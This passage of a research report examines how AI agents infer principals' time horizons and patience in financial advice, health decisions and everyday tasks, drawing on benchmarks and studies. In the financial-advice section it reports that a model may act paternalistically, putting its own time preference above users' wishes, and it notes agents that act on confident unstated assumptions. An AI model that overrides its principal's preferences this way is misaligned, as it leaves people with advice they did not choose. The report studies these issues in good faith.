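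Almost none of the respondents mentioned wanting to leave money to heirs, a motive that could explain so much saving. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may be acting paternalistically, recommending more saving than people would choose, to protect them from saving too little. If so, it is replacing their time preference with one intended to be better for them.

Part of the patience may come from how the study converted text into numbers. In the revised paper's worked example, a 26-year-old with $24,380 in savings wants to enjoy life more and asks where to put money as interest rates fall. GPT-5.2 suggests investing 15 to 25 per cent of each pay cheque and moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this to $12,445 going into share funds that year and $5,400 into cash and bonds. The $5,400 is exactly twelve monthly payments of $450, the midpoint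 of the range suggested for fun, so the study apparently counted spending money as savings. One example can't show how often this happened, but each such error would make the advice look more patient than it was.

In the same example, the person didn't say when they would need the money. GPT-5.2 handled this well. It recommended index funds for money that could stay invested for at least five years, and savings accounts and government bonds for goals one to five years away, so the reader could pick the advice that applied to them. The conversion dropped the condition and put the whole $12,445 into shares. An agent that invests for its principal also has to turn conditional advice into specific purchases, so it has to find out which case applies or assume one.

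### What a fuller prompt adds

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with their own prompt. They gave the person's age, job, income and accounts, told the model to act in the person's interest, and stated what returns and taxes to expect. On the time horizon, they added that the person had a normal life expectancy and retirement age, had no dependants, and did not care about wealth after death.

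The implied discount factor fell from 1.044 to 0.99, which is within the ordinary range. At 0.99, satisfaction in thirty years counts for about three-quarters as much as satisfaction today. Spending also fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner.

The clearest change was in retirement withdrawals. With ordinary prompts, 98 per cent of withdrawals were no more than 4 per cent of the retiree's savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. With the fuller prompt, only 9 per cent were that small. The rule sets the same rate at 85 as at 65, although an 85-year-old usually has fewer years to provide for. An 85-year-old who expected to live to 90 could spend about a fifth of their savings each year. The rule protects people from running out of money, but someone who follows it to the end will probably die with much of their savings unspent.

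These improvements may not be due to the statements about time, because the fuller prompt changed many things at once. For example, it required exact amounts instead of written advice, which removed the conversion step and any errors in it. To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers would have to add only one sentence about it to the ordinary prompts.

Few users will write such a prompt unaided. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan, his business school. The paper doesn't count how many respondents stated a horizon. Only 28 per cent of the investment requests contained a digit, so at most 28 per cent of them gave a horizon in figures, and many of those digits must have been ages or sums of money. About 40 per cent of respondents mentioned retirement somewhere in their three prompts. An agent that knew their ages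 could estimate when they would retire, but that date would give the horizon only for their retirement savings.

The survey also asked about respondents' time preferences, but the March 2026 version of the paper doesn't report whether more patient people received more patient advice. The simulation couldn't have shown this, because it matched prompts by age, income and employment and picked a new one every year. Each simulated life therefore combines prompts from dozens of people with different degrees of patience. The 1.044 figure describes the advice as a whole and doesn't measure how well it suited any individual.

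How people wrote affected the advice. Prompts by women led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to women. To separate the effect of the writing from that of the writer's sex, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal it. About a third of the difference in risky investments came from the label alone, and the rest from what men and women had written. Neither the label nor the writing is a reliable sign of when someone will need their money. Agliata and Hasso found the opposite tendency in Claude, which recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women, so a principal can't assume that a biased agent will recommend less risk to women.

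The study's one-shot design did not allow GPT-5.2 to ask questions and get answers, a limitation that Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge and tried to offset by asking for three detailed prompts. If GPT-5.2 had asked when the person would need the money, the conversion rules would have recorded zero for every investment because the reply contained no amounts. The simulated person would then have spent that year's whole income, so the study would have counted a useful question as terrible advice.

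### How human advisers compare

It is fairer to judge models against human advisers, who are the alternative, than against an ideal adviser. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares 190 professional advisers with nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model read about the same ten fictional wealthy clients and picked one of seven portfolios for each client.

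Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between the clients. On the researchers' assumptions, £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100, or 18 per cent less, under the most cautious model. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them overall.

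Fees cancel most of the advisers' lead. A typical charge of 1 per cent a year would reduce the result of following a human adviser to about £190,300, and with a charge above 1.03 per cent the client would do better with even the most cautious model. This assumes that the model's advice is free and that clients follow both kinds of advice equally well. A client who sells everything in a crash because nobody talked them out of it would do worse than either estimate.

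The comparison also depends on the horizon the researchers chose. A cautious portfolio is expensive over 20 years but may be right for a client who needs the money in two. The average recommendation therefore can't show whether the models were too cautious, because that depends on which clients they were cautious with. Most of the models responded less to differences between clients than the advisers did, so they probably weren't cautious with the right ones.

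Human advisers make a different mistake. In *Financial advice behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the study with two AI models, Baeckström and Matkovskyy asked advisers how they invested their own money and their real clients' money. Advisers with more of their own wealth in shares also had clients with more in shares. An adviser one standard deviation above average in their own holdings had clients about 0.3 standard deviations above average. The link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

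Advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios, though their own holdings made no difference to recommendations of safer ones. Every adviser saw the same ten fictional clients, which helps to rule out the possibility that the advice differed because adventurous clients seek out adventurous advisers, rather than because advisers impose their preferences. Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite two earlier studies, by Foerster and colleagues and by Linnainmaa and colleagues, in which clients also ended up with investments like their advisers' own.

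The study measured how much risk advisers took, not how far ahead they planned, but the same habit could easily affect their planning horizon too. The advisers were 39 on average, decades from their own retirement. A level of risk that feels normal to them may be far too high for a client who retires next year.

Language models have no savings of their own, but Gemini's recommendations strongly followed an adviser's portfolio, especially at the riskiest end, when researchers included that portfolio and the adviser's personal details in the prompt. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the details. ChatGPT showed essentially no effect either way. A firm that gives its agent the persona of a particular adviser should therefore leave out how that adviser invests.

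The advisers completed the survey in late 2019 and early 2020 and worked in private banking in Western Europe, so the results may not hold for advisers whose clients have $20,000. The King's researchers favour a hybrid in which AI drafts the advice and a qualified person can override it. Overrides would correct some of the models' misplaced caution, but they would also let the adviser's own preferences influence the advice again. An adviser who raises the share of risky investments should have to record which fact about the client justifies the change. The obvious fact to check is the date when the client will need the money.

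## Health decisions made for or with a patient

A person's patience about money is a poor guide to their patience about health. An agent that has learned its principal's discount rate for money therefore can't rely on that rate when helping them decide whether to start a preventive drug.

### Money answers and health answers

*Value for the Future and Preventive Health Behavior* (Chapman, Brewer and colleagues, 2001) compared how 679 university employees discounted future money and future health. One question asked them to imagine that their car had been towed and to choose between a $70 fine now and a fine of $10 to $120 in four months. Another asked them to choose between seven days of flu starting today and one to twelve days of flu in four months. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.24. At that correlation, someone in the half of the group that discounts money less has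 about a 58 per cent chance of being in the half that discounts health less, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Noise explains some of this. About 150 of the employees answered again a year later, and their flu answers had a correlation of only 0.26 with their earlier ones. Someone's answer about a fine was therefore almost as good a guide to their flu answer as their flu answer from the year before. But in an earlier study by Gretchen Chapman, answers to different questions about money had an average correlation of 0.82, and answers to different questions about health had one of 0.64, both much higher than the correlation between money answers and health answers.

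Attema and colleagues found the same weak link between money and health discounting in their Paris sample. To measure health discounting, they asked people when in the next 20 years they would prefer to be free of a mild but constant back pain. The rank correlation with the money answers was 0.22. Leaving ties aside, this means that the person in a pair who discounts money more also discounts health more about 61 per cent of the time. *Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand* reports a similar correlation of 0.20.

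Studies also disagree about whether people discount money or health more steeply. The table gives annual rates.

| Study | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Attema and colleagues, Paris | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Thai sample | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Fredslund and colleagues, cited in the Thai study | 27.8% | 29.4% |
| Chapman and colleagues, older people with high blood pressure | 265% | 1,125% |

The last row comes from interviews in which, on average, people treated $200 now as equal to $382 in six months. They treated a drug that cut chest pain by 20 per cent at once as equal to one that cut it by 70 per cent after six months. *Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments, also found that people tend to be less patient about health than about money.

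Part of the disagreement may come from curved utility. Attema and colleagues cite evidence that extra years of life lose their value faster than extra dollars do, so a method that assumes linear utility would overstate the discounting of health more than of money. Another part comes from whether the question is about a gain or a loss. *Discounting future green* (Hardisty and Weber, 2009) found that people discounted health gains more than other gains, and health losses less than other losses. The university employees had negative rates on average for both the fine and the flu, meaning they preferred to get them over with. An agent therefore can't convert a money rate into a health rate with a fixed correction.

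Standard theory applies one discount rate to everything, as Chapman and Elstein (1995) point out in *Valuing the Future*. Fisher's argument suggests that people don't do this because they can move money between years but not health. Chapman (2002), in *Your Money or Your Health*, tested this by telling some participants that health and money could be traded for each other and telling others that they could not. The first group's answers about health agreed more closely with their answers about money than the second group's did.

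Health records, including missed check-ups, also give an agent almost no evidence of how much most patients value their future health. Among the university employees, answers to the flu question had a correlation of only 0.06 with having a flu vaccination. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the average correlation between discount rates and preventive behaviour was 0.04. It also describes a study of 978 adults in which those with especially high discount rates were about 25 per cent less likely to have seen a dentist in the past two years, so people at the extremes may differ from everyone else.

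### How long a treatment takes to help

A preventive drug inconveniences patients from the first day and helps them later, if at all. Doctors call this delay the time to benefit, which is how long a group of patients must take a treatment before it has helped a stated number of them.

*Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* describes an analysis by Yourman and colleagues of eight trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, in 65,383 adults aged 50 to 75 with no known heart or artery disease. Treating 100 people for 2.5 years prevented one major event, such as a heart attack or stroke (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4 years). The review concludes that statins are most appropriate for people who can expect to live longer than 2.5 years. It puts median life expectancy at about 12 years for a healthy 75-year-old woman and under five for a frail person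 of that age with several diseases.

A healthy woman of 75 might expect to live another 12 years, and a frail man of 75 another four. Both should live longer than 2.5 years, so on this test both could take a statin. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how they value the outcomes, as a rough calculation with some invented figures shows. The calculation assumes that the drug keeps preventing 0.4 events a year per 100 people, and that each event would leave the person disabled for life, in a state they consider half as good as full health.

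In 100 people like the woman, the drug prevents 4.8 events over 12 years, each of which would have caused an average of six years of disability. The drug therefore prevents 28.8 years of disability, which is as bad as losing 14.4 healthy years, or 53 days per person. Over 12 years of treatment, the benefit is 4.4 days per person per year. In 100 people like the man, the drug prevents 1.6 events over four years, each of which would have caused two years of disability, so the benefit is 1.5 days per person per year.

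These are break-even points. If taking the pill, with its side effects and blood tests, feels as bad to the woman as losing more than 4.4 days of health a year, she should decline it. Discounting lowers the break-even point, because the nuisance starts now and most of the benefit comes later. The table shows the effect of a British government rate of 3.5 per cent and of a 33 per cent rate, the average that Matousek and colleagues found across experiments after correcting for publication bias.

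| Patient | No discounting | 3.5% a year | 33% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 12 years to live | 4.4 days | 4.1 days | 2.3 days |
| Frail, 4 years to live | 1.5 days | 1.4 days | 1.2 days |

Now suppose the statin makes the woman's muscles ache and she hates feeling like a patient, so she puts the burden at a week a year. She should decline at all three rates. The man already takes eight pills a day and puts the burden of a ninth at two days a year, which is also above his break-even point. But if he thinks life after a stroke would be worth nothing to him, his break-even point doubles to between 2.4 and 2.9 days, and he should accept. Such a view isn't unusual. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, living on a breathing tube or needing care from others as equal to death or worse.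 An agent that considered only life expectancy would recommend the statin more strongly to the woman, even though she should decline it.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A life expectancy of four years is a median, and if the man's risk of dying is constant, he has about a 35 per cent chance of dying within 2.5 years. The constant rate of 0.4 events a year may be too low for the woman, since *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial* reports that the benefit grows with longer treatment. It also says that trials of starting statins after age 70 were still under way. The calculation counts disability avoided but no extra years of life, because only one of the eight trials in the Yourman analysis found that statins reduced deaths.

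An agent can estimate which row of the table applies from the patient's age, diagnoses and frailty. The medical chart doesn't contain the patient's discount rate, how burdensome they find the pill or how bad they think disability would be. A short life expectancy isn't evidence of impatience. Someone with a year to live may accept a harsh treatment for the chance to attend a daughter's wedding in ten months. The wedding is a date of need, and the agent will only learn about it from the patient or the family.

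### The rate a health agency uses

Health agencies face similar trade-offs for whole populations, and they publish the discount rate they use. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. Maloney and Afentou's *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* reports that NICE normally discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5 per cent a year. In exceptional circumstances, NICE allows 1.5 per cent to better reflect the long-term benefits of treatments that may be cures. A healthy year 20 years from now counts for about half as much as one today at the 3.5 per cent rate, and about three-quarters as much at 1.5 per cent.

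HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the same 3.5 per cent for government projects of up to 30 years. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the formula behind it:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

Here g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. L allows for catastrophes, and δ is pure time preference. More than half of the rate therefore reflects the expectation that people will be richer and gain less from an extra pound. That expectation gives a patient no reason to care less about being able to walk in 2046. Attema and colleagues point out that health tends to improve more slowly than the economy grows, which is one argument for discounting health at a lower rate than money.

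Only the 0.5 per cent resembles patience, and it is a policy choice about society. L doesn't describe the patient's own risk of dying, which an agent would already have counted in the life expectancy. Unlike an agent with a single principal, an agency also has to compare treatments for different people who draw on the same budget. It needs one discount rate because it could hardly compare them fairly if each patient's treatment had its own.

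People's discount rates for health vary too much for one figure to represent everyone. In the Paris study, the middle half of the estimated rates ranged from −6.3 to 39.2 per cent a year, and about 44 per cent of people had a negative rate. Someone with a negative rate who could be free of back pain for only ten of the next 20 years would choose the last ten, but an agent using a rate of 3.5 per cent would choose the first ten for them.

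The agency's rate is still a tolerable starting point if the agent discloses that it is using it. The rate is close to the Paris median of 2.2 per cent, and in the statin case it moves the woman's break-even point by only 0.3 days. The rate matters more for a decision like giving up smoking at 30, where much of the benefit is decades away.

### Whether medical chatbots ask about goals

Patients who can talk can supply information missing from their charts if someone asks. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a standard one and one trained to seek context, called Wayfinding AI. In the conversations that participants shared, 90.1 per cent of the standard version's first replies contained no questions, compared with 4.2 per cent of Wayfinding AI's. Participants rated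 Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better at understanding their goals, but they had no clear preference about which to use in future. Wayfinding AI also had a different screen layout, which may account for some of the difference.

Most of its questions were about medical facts, such as whether the person had had a recent infection, surgery or injury. A few were about aims, such as what someone hoped to achieve with a workout plan, but the researchers didn't count these separately. They found that the placement of questions matters. In an earlier round, the questions came in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

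The main tests of medical chatbots give developers little reason to train models to ask about patients' goals. OpenAI's HealthBench has a context-seeking theme, but *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes it as testing whether a model notices missing clinical details and asks for them. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents that book appointments and manage prescriptions for simulated patients. It scores safety, triage, workflow accuracy, task completion, helpfulness and conversational quality. None of these specifically covers what the patient wants or by when. Even on triage (judging how urgent a problem is), the models' pass rates ranged from 32 to 88 per cent. Agents often carried out an administrative request without checking the patient's symptoms.

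A test can also assume a goal that the patient may not share. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 physicians on which preventive services a doctor should raise with two fictional patients. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.83. In three of the four scenarios, four of the models beat the physicians on years of life gained per service chosen. But neither patient had expressed any wishes, and a score based on years of life would penalise a model for respecting a patient who cared more about comfort.

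*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) comes closest to measuring how models trade comfort against survival. The study gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 one cancer case and one heart case. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

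With no preference stated, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. Every model always acknowledged the patient's values, but stating them moved the rating by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. That is 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible shift on a scale with a range of four points, though Basu also describes it as 3 to 7 per cent. When a statement implied a direction, Gemini's rating moved that way 62.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's always did.

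In the heart case, GPT-5.2's default was two points more aggressive than Claude's. Statements about quality or length of life moved the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, so a patient's choice of chatbot could affect the advice more than what they said they wanted. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned didn't help. Making it score each treatment against those values seemed to help a little, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

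Basu's study is a small pilot with two cases, one answer per condition and the models' ratings of themselves. It included no patients, so it can't show whether a default of 2.0 or 3.5 is closer to what people with these illnesses would choose. To find out, researchers would have to give patients and models the same cases and compare their choices. Until they do, a developer has no good evidence that a chatbot's default balance between comfort and survival suits the patients who use it.

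### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

When a patient is unconscious or confused, someone else, usually a relative, has to decide for them. Doctors call this person a surrogate, and the surrogate is supposed to choose as the patient would have. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises.

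Researchers test surrogates by asking patients what they would want in hypothetical situations and asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life. The studies therefore mostly test whether a surrogate knows when the patient would want to be kept alive, and provide little evidence about slower trade-offs such as the statin.

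In a review cited by *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. For dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent across studies, with a range from 33 to 100.

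Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. For one study of hypothetical strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that surrogates predicted 96 per cent of patients' answers about whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.18, and in the scenario where surrogates did worst, it was −0.02.

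The evidence is mixed on whether discussing preferences with the patient beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. In one of the dementia studies, surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate. The review with the 68 per cent figure found no significant improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. An agent that helps a family should therefore not treat a relative's confidence as evidence of accuracy.

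Surrogates may also value the patient's future differently than the patient does. In the experiments with money, people were more patient for others than for themselves. But *Intertemporal Decision‐Making in Health Behaviours* describes research in which people were less patient about others' health than about their own.

### Predicting preferences by computer

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose from similar people's answers. Rid and Wendler argued that, for an average person, the predictor should do at least as well as surrogates.

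Critics object that predicting a patient's preferences from age, race or income threatens the patient's autonomy, because the decision is not based on the patient's own values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version meant to answer this objection. The predictor, called the P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on text from the patient's own life, such as social media posts. The paper argues that the P4 is technically feasible, but the case for it still rests more on argument than on tests with patients.

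The P4's own weakness is that it often has little relevant data, since few people write about ventilators while they are well. If a patient did leave a clear statement about the treatment, the family could read it without the model. If not, the model has to guess from remarks about other things. The life-story study found that a person's story was an inadequate guide for surrogates making end-of-life decisions, which is discouraging for a predictor built on similar material. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 on those two grounds but proposes another AI predictor in its place.

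Defenders can reply that a predictor has to be compared with current practice. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points to surrogates' errors and to the distress of deciding alone. It adds that often no option is medically superior, so the choice has to depend on the patient's values. A predictor that was right 75 per cent of the time could help if it was also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

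A harder objection is that illness changes what people want. A P4 would learn mostly from the years when the patient was healthy, and nobody can check its prediction against the wishes of a patient who can no longer express any. Preferences can also shift quickly. In an experiment described in the review of discounting and unhealthy behaviour, smokers discounted both money and cigarettes more steeply after at least 13 hours without smoking. Surrogates and written instructions have the same problem, so the objection doesn't favour them over a P4. But it is a reason to give recent statements more weight, and to ask patients again after a diagnosis while they can still answer. No predictor can settle whether an earlier wish should bind someone whose wishes have since changed.

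*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates who had made health decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a tool that predicts what the patient would choose. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests instead. Many of those interviewed thought that surrogates should have the final say, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities.

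An agent that assists a surrogate can at least include the time frame in questions about what the patient would want. "Would she want a ventilator?" omits it, but a patient might accept two weeks on a ventilator for a good chance of going home and refuse it if she would probably need it for the rest of her life.

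## Scheduling, purchasing and software tasks

Replacing a washing machine, accepting a meeting or fixing a bug often involves a choice between the option that takes the least money or effort now and one that is better in the long run. People rarely think of these as decisions about time, but an agent that handles them has to assume how long the result must last, even if nobody mentions it.

### How long the washing machine has to last

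Suppose a principal's washing machine breaks and the agent finds two replacements. The cheap one costs $400, uses $120 of electricity and water a year, and lasts eight years. The durable one costs $700, uses $60 a year, and lasts sixteen. The durable machine costs $300 more but saves $60 a year, so it recovers the extra cost after five years.

| Years of use | Total cost, cheap machine | Total cost, durable machine | Better choice |
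|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $640 | $820 | Cheap, by $180 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Equal |
| 8 | $1,360 | $1,180 | Durable, by $180 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,300 | Durable, by $700 |

The ten-year total for the cheap machine includes $400 for a second one, because the first wears out after eight years.

A principal who discounts the future needs longer to recover the extra $300. With an annual discount rate r, the savings on running costs repay it after n years if

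60 × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r > 300

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the durable machine's lower running costs repay its extra price in 5.9 years, and at 10 per cent in 7.3 years. At 20 per cent, a typical credit card rate in the earlier examples, lower running costs alone never repay it, but the durable machine still becomes the better buy after eight years, when the cheap one needs replacing. At the default discount rates that Fish and colleagues measured, the most patient language model would switch to the durable machine at about 5.7 years of use and the least patient at about eight.

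For any discount rate from 0 to 20 per cent, the durable machine becomes the better choice somewhere between five and eight years of use. Someone who will use the machine for two years should therefore buy the cheaper one, and someone who will use it for ten should buy the durable one, however patient they are. The agent should first ask how long the principal will use the machine, and it needs to know how patient they are only if the answer is between five and eight years.

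The agent can't safely infer the time horizon for one decision from another. The house buyer with $20,000 will move in two years but may take the washing machine along. Resale value also matters. After two years the durable machine has cost $180 more, so it is still the better buy if it would sell for over $180 more than the cheap one. If the agent knows none of this and considers two years and ten years equally likely, the durable machine is the safer guess, with an average loss of $90. Under the rule for when to ask, avoiding that loss easily justifies a ten-second question.

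### The same choice in code and calendars

In software, the horizon is often easier to measure in future changes than in years. Suppose a quick fix takes one hour but makes every later change take three hours, while a clean solution takes five hours and keeps each later change to one. With n later changes, the quick fix takes 1 + 3n hours in total and the clean solution takes 5 + n, so the clean solution saves time if there are more than two changes. The instruction "make this work" could apply to a script that the principal will run once on Friday, which needs only the quick fix, or to a billing system that a company will adapt every month, which needs the clean solution.

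A free hour in a calendar can also have a use that the calendar doesn't show. Suppose the principal has seven free hours before next Friday, when a report that needs six more hours of work is due. If a colleague asks for one of those hours, accepting leaves enough time for the report, but accepting a second such request makes it late. An agent that checks only whether each hour is free will accept both. To avoid this, it needs to know the deadline and how much work is left, but not how patient the principal is.

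### Agents that fill gaps without asking

Several research teams have tested what agents do when an instruction omits something important. None of the tests below varied how long the principal would use the result, so they mostly show by analogy how an agent would treat a missing time horizon.

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects that human annotators had judged complete. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a vague summary. Six models then tried to write the code from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who knew the missing details.

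Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74 per cent compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80 per cent of their success rate with full reports, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 61 per cent of its own.

The researchers had to make questions compulsory in that experiment because the models otherwise asked hardly any. When they made questions optional and mixed full reports with vague ones, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44 per cent of the vague ones. A prompt that called questions critical to success cut this to 18 per cent. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions with any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B asked about almost every report, including the full ones, once the prompt encouraged it.

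The summaries mainly left out technical details such as code snippets and error messages, and the paper's categories of missing information don't include deadlines or how long the code has to last. An agent can often recover a technical detail by itself. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, which kept their questions few and useful. But the same search would reveal little about the principal's plans, although ten years of regular changes to a project would suggest that more are coming.

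One remedy is to have a separate agent look for missing information. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague versions of the same 500 tasks. With a second agent writing the code, the system solved 69.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent that did both jobs. The two-agent system also saved its questions for the harder tasks. The missing details again came from bug reports, so the result is not evidence about timing in particular.

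*CONTRA* (2026) objects that the Ask or Assume method still leaves the model to decide whether to ask, and that the model often misses necessary questions. CONTRA instead generates a broad set of possible questions and then filters them. With a limit of five questions per task, it was better than Ask or Assume at finding necessary questions while avoiding needless ones, in agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. But it looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. A quick fix and a clean solution can behave identically when first written, so the filter could discard a question about how long the code will be used.

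### Where timing does appear among the missing details

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, covered a wider range of work. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks by removing one or two pieces of information from each. They ran agents on these versions to check which omissions mattered, then gave the agents a simulated user to ask. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 (except on code repair), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

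The table gives the average percentage of tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Kind of work | Complete instructions | Details missing | Details missing, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91 | 73 | 79 |

Models differ widely in how often they ask questions, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 97 per cent of its attempts at the tool tasks. In code repair, its questions raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent, slightly above the 88 per cent it achieved with complete instructions. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in code repair.

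Pu and colleagues' classification of missing details has a time category covering time ranges, deadlines and periods. This is one of the few places where the research directly addresses the principal's time horizon, because a missing deadline would leave out when the principal needs the result. But both examples, "last 12 months" and "Q1 2024", specify which data to use rather than when the result is needed. They don't report results for this category separately, and the classification has no entry for how long the result has to last.

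They also found that replacing a detail with vague words lowered success rates more than deleting it, which probably holds for time horizons too. In a trial on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 19 per cent of the time with vague wording and 30 per cent with deletion. The researchers suggest that vague wording often leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas an omission is easier to notice. A principal who asks for a washing machine that "will last a while" may therefore get a worse guess than one who doesn't mention how long it should last.

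The description of the user also affected how many questions the agents asked. When told that the user was in a live session, waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points on a measure of partial progress. If a developer tells an agent not to bother the principal, the agent will probably make more assumptions without telling the principal.

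*π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether personal assistants anticipate what their users want. Five simulated users, including a law trainee and a pharmacist, each bring 20 tasks that partly build on one another. The tasks contain 524 unstated requirements. The proactivity score is the average share of requirements that an agent either meets unprompted or draws out with a specific question, rather than waiting for the user to supply them.

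Scores for the nine models ranged from 43 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 67 per cent for GPT-5.4. Each model's questions drew out only 8 to 12 per cent of the requirements, while the users had to supply 26 to 47 per cent themselves. Because the user eventually reveals every missing detail, the benchmark doesn't measure how well the models do without them. Even with all the details, the models satisfied only 52 to 68 per cent of the checks on the finished work.

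Past conversations were a better source of information than questions. Removing the earlier sessions that a task built on reduced proactivity by an average of 9.5 percentage points, but reduced the quality of the finished work by only 2.5. An assistant that remembers a principal saying last month that their lease ends in spring might not need to ask how long they will keep the washing machine.

Some of the unstated requirements in π-BENCH are about timing. In one task, the user, a law trainee, asks the agent to send a text message about handing over court documents, but doesn't say that the pickup is at 11:30 the next morning or that the recipient must reply by 8 that evening. GPT-5.4 asked for the missing details before sending anything. Kimi K2.5 first sent a message with no pickup time, and none of its messages included the reply deadline. Both details are times when the user needs something,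 so the example bears directly on the time horizon. But it is only one task, the benchmark has no separate score for timing, and its worked examples don't involve patience or how long the user will keep something.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

An agent that has learned what its principal wants may still fail to get it. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* isolates this problem by giving the agent the user's preferences at the start. In its scheduling test, the agent manages one day of a user's calendar and is told how much the user values each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second agent, whose preferences are the reverse of the user's, asks for a meeting. It always opens by requesting a time when the user is busy, but at least three slots are free in both calendars. The first agent scores 1 for booking the user's favourite of these slots and 0 for the least favourite.

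GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash booked nearly every meeting, but Microsoft reports that their average scores were below 0.5. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

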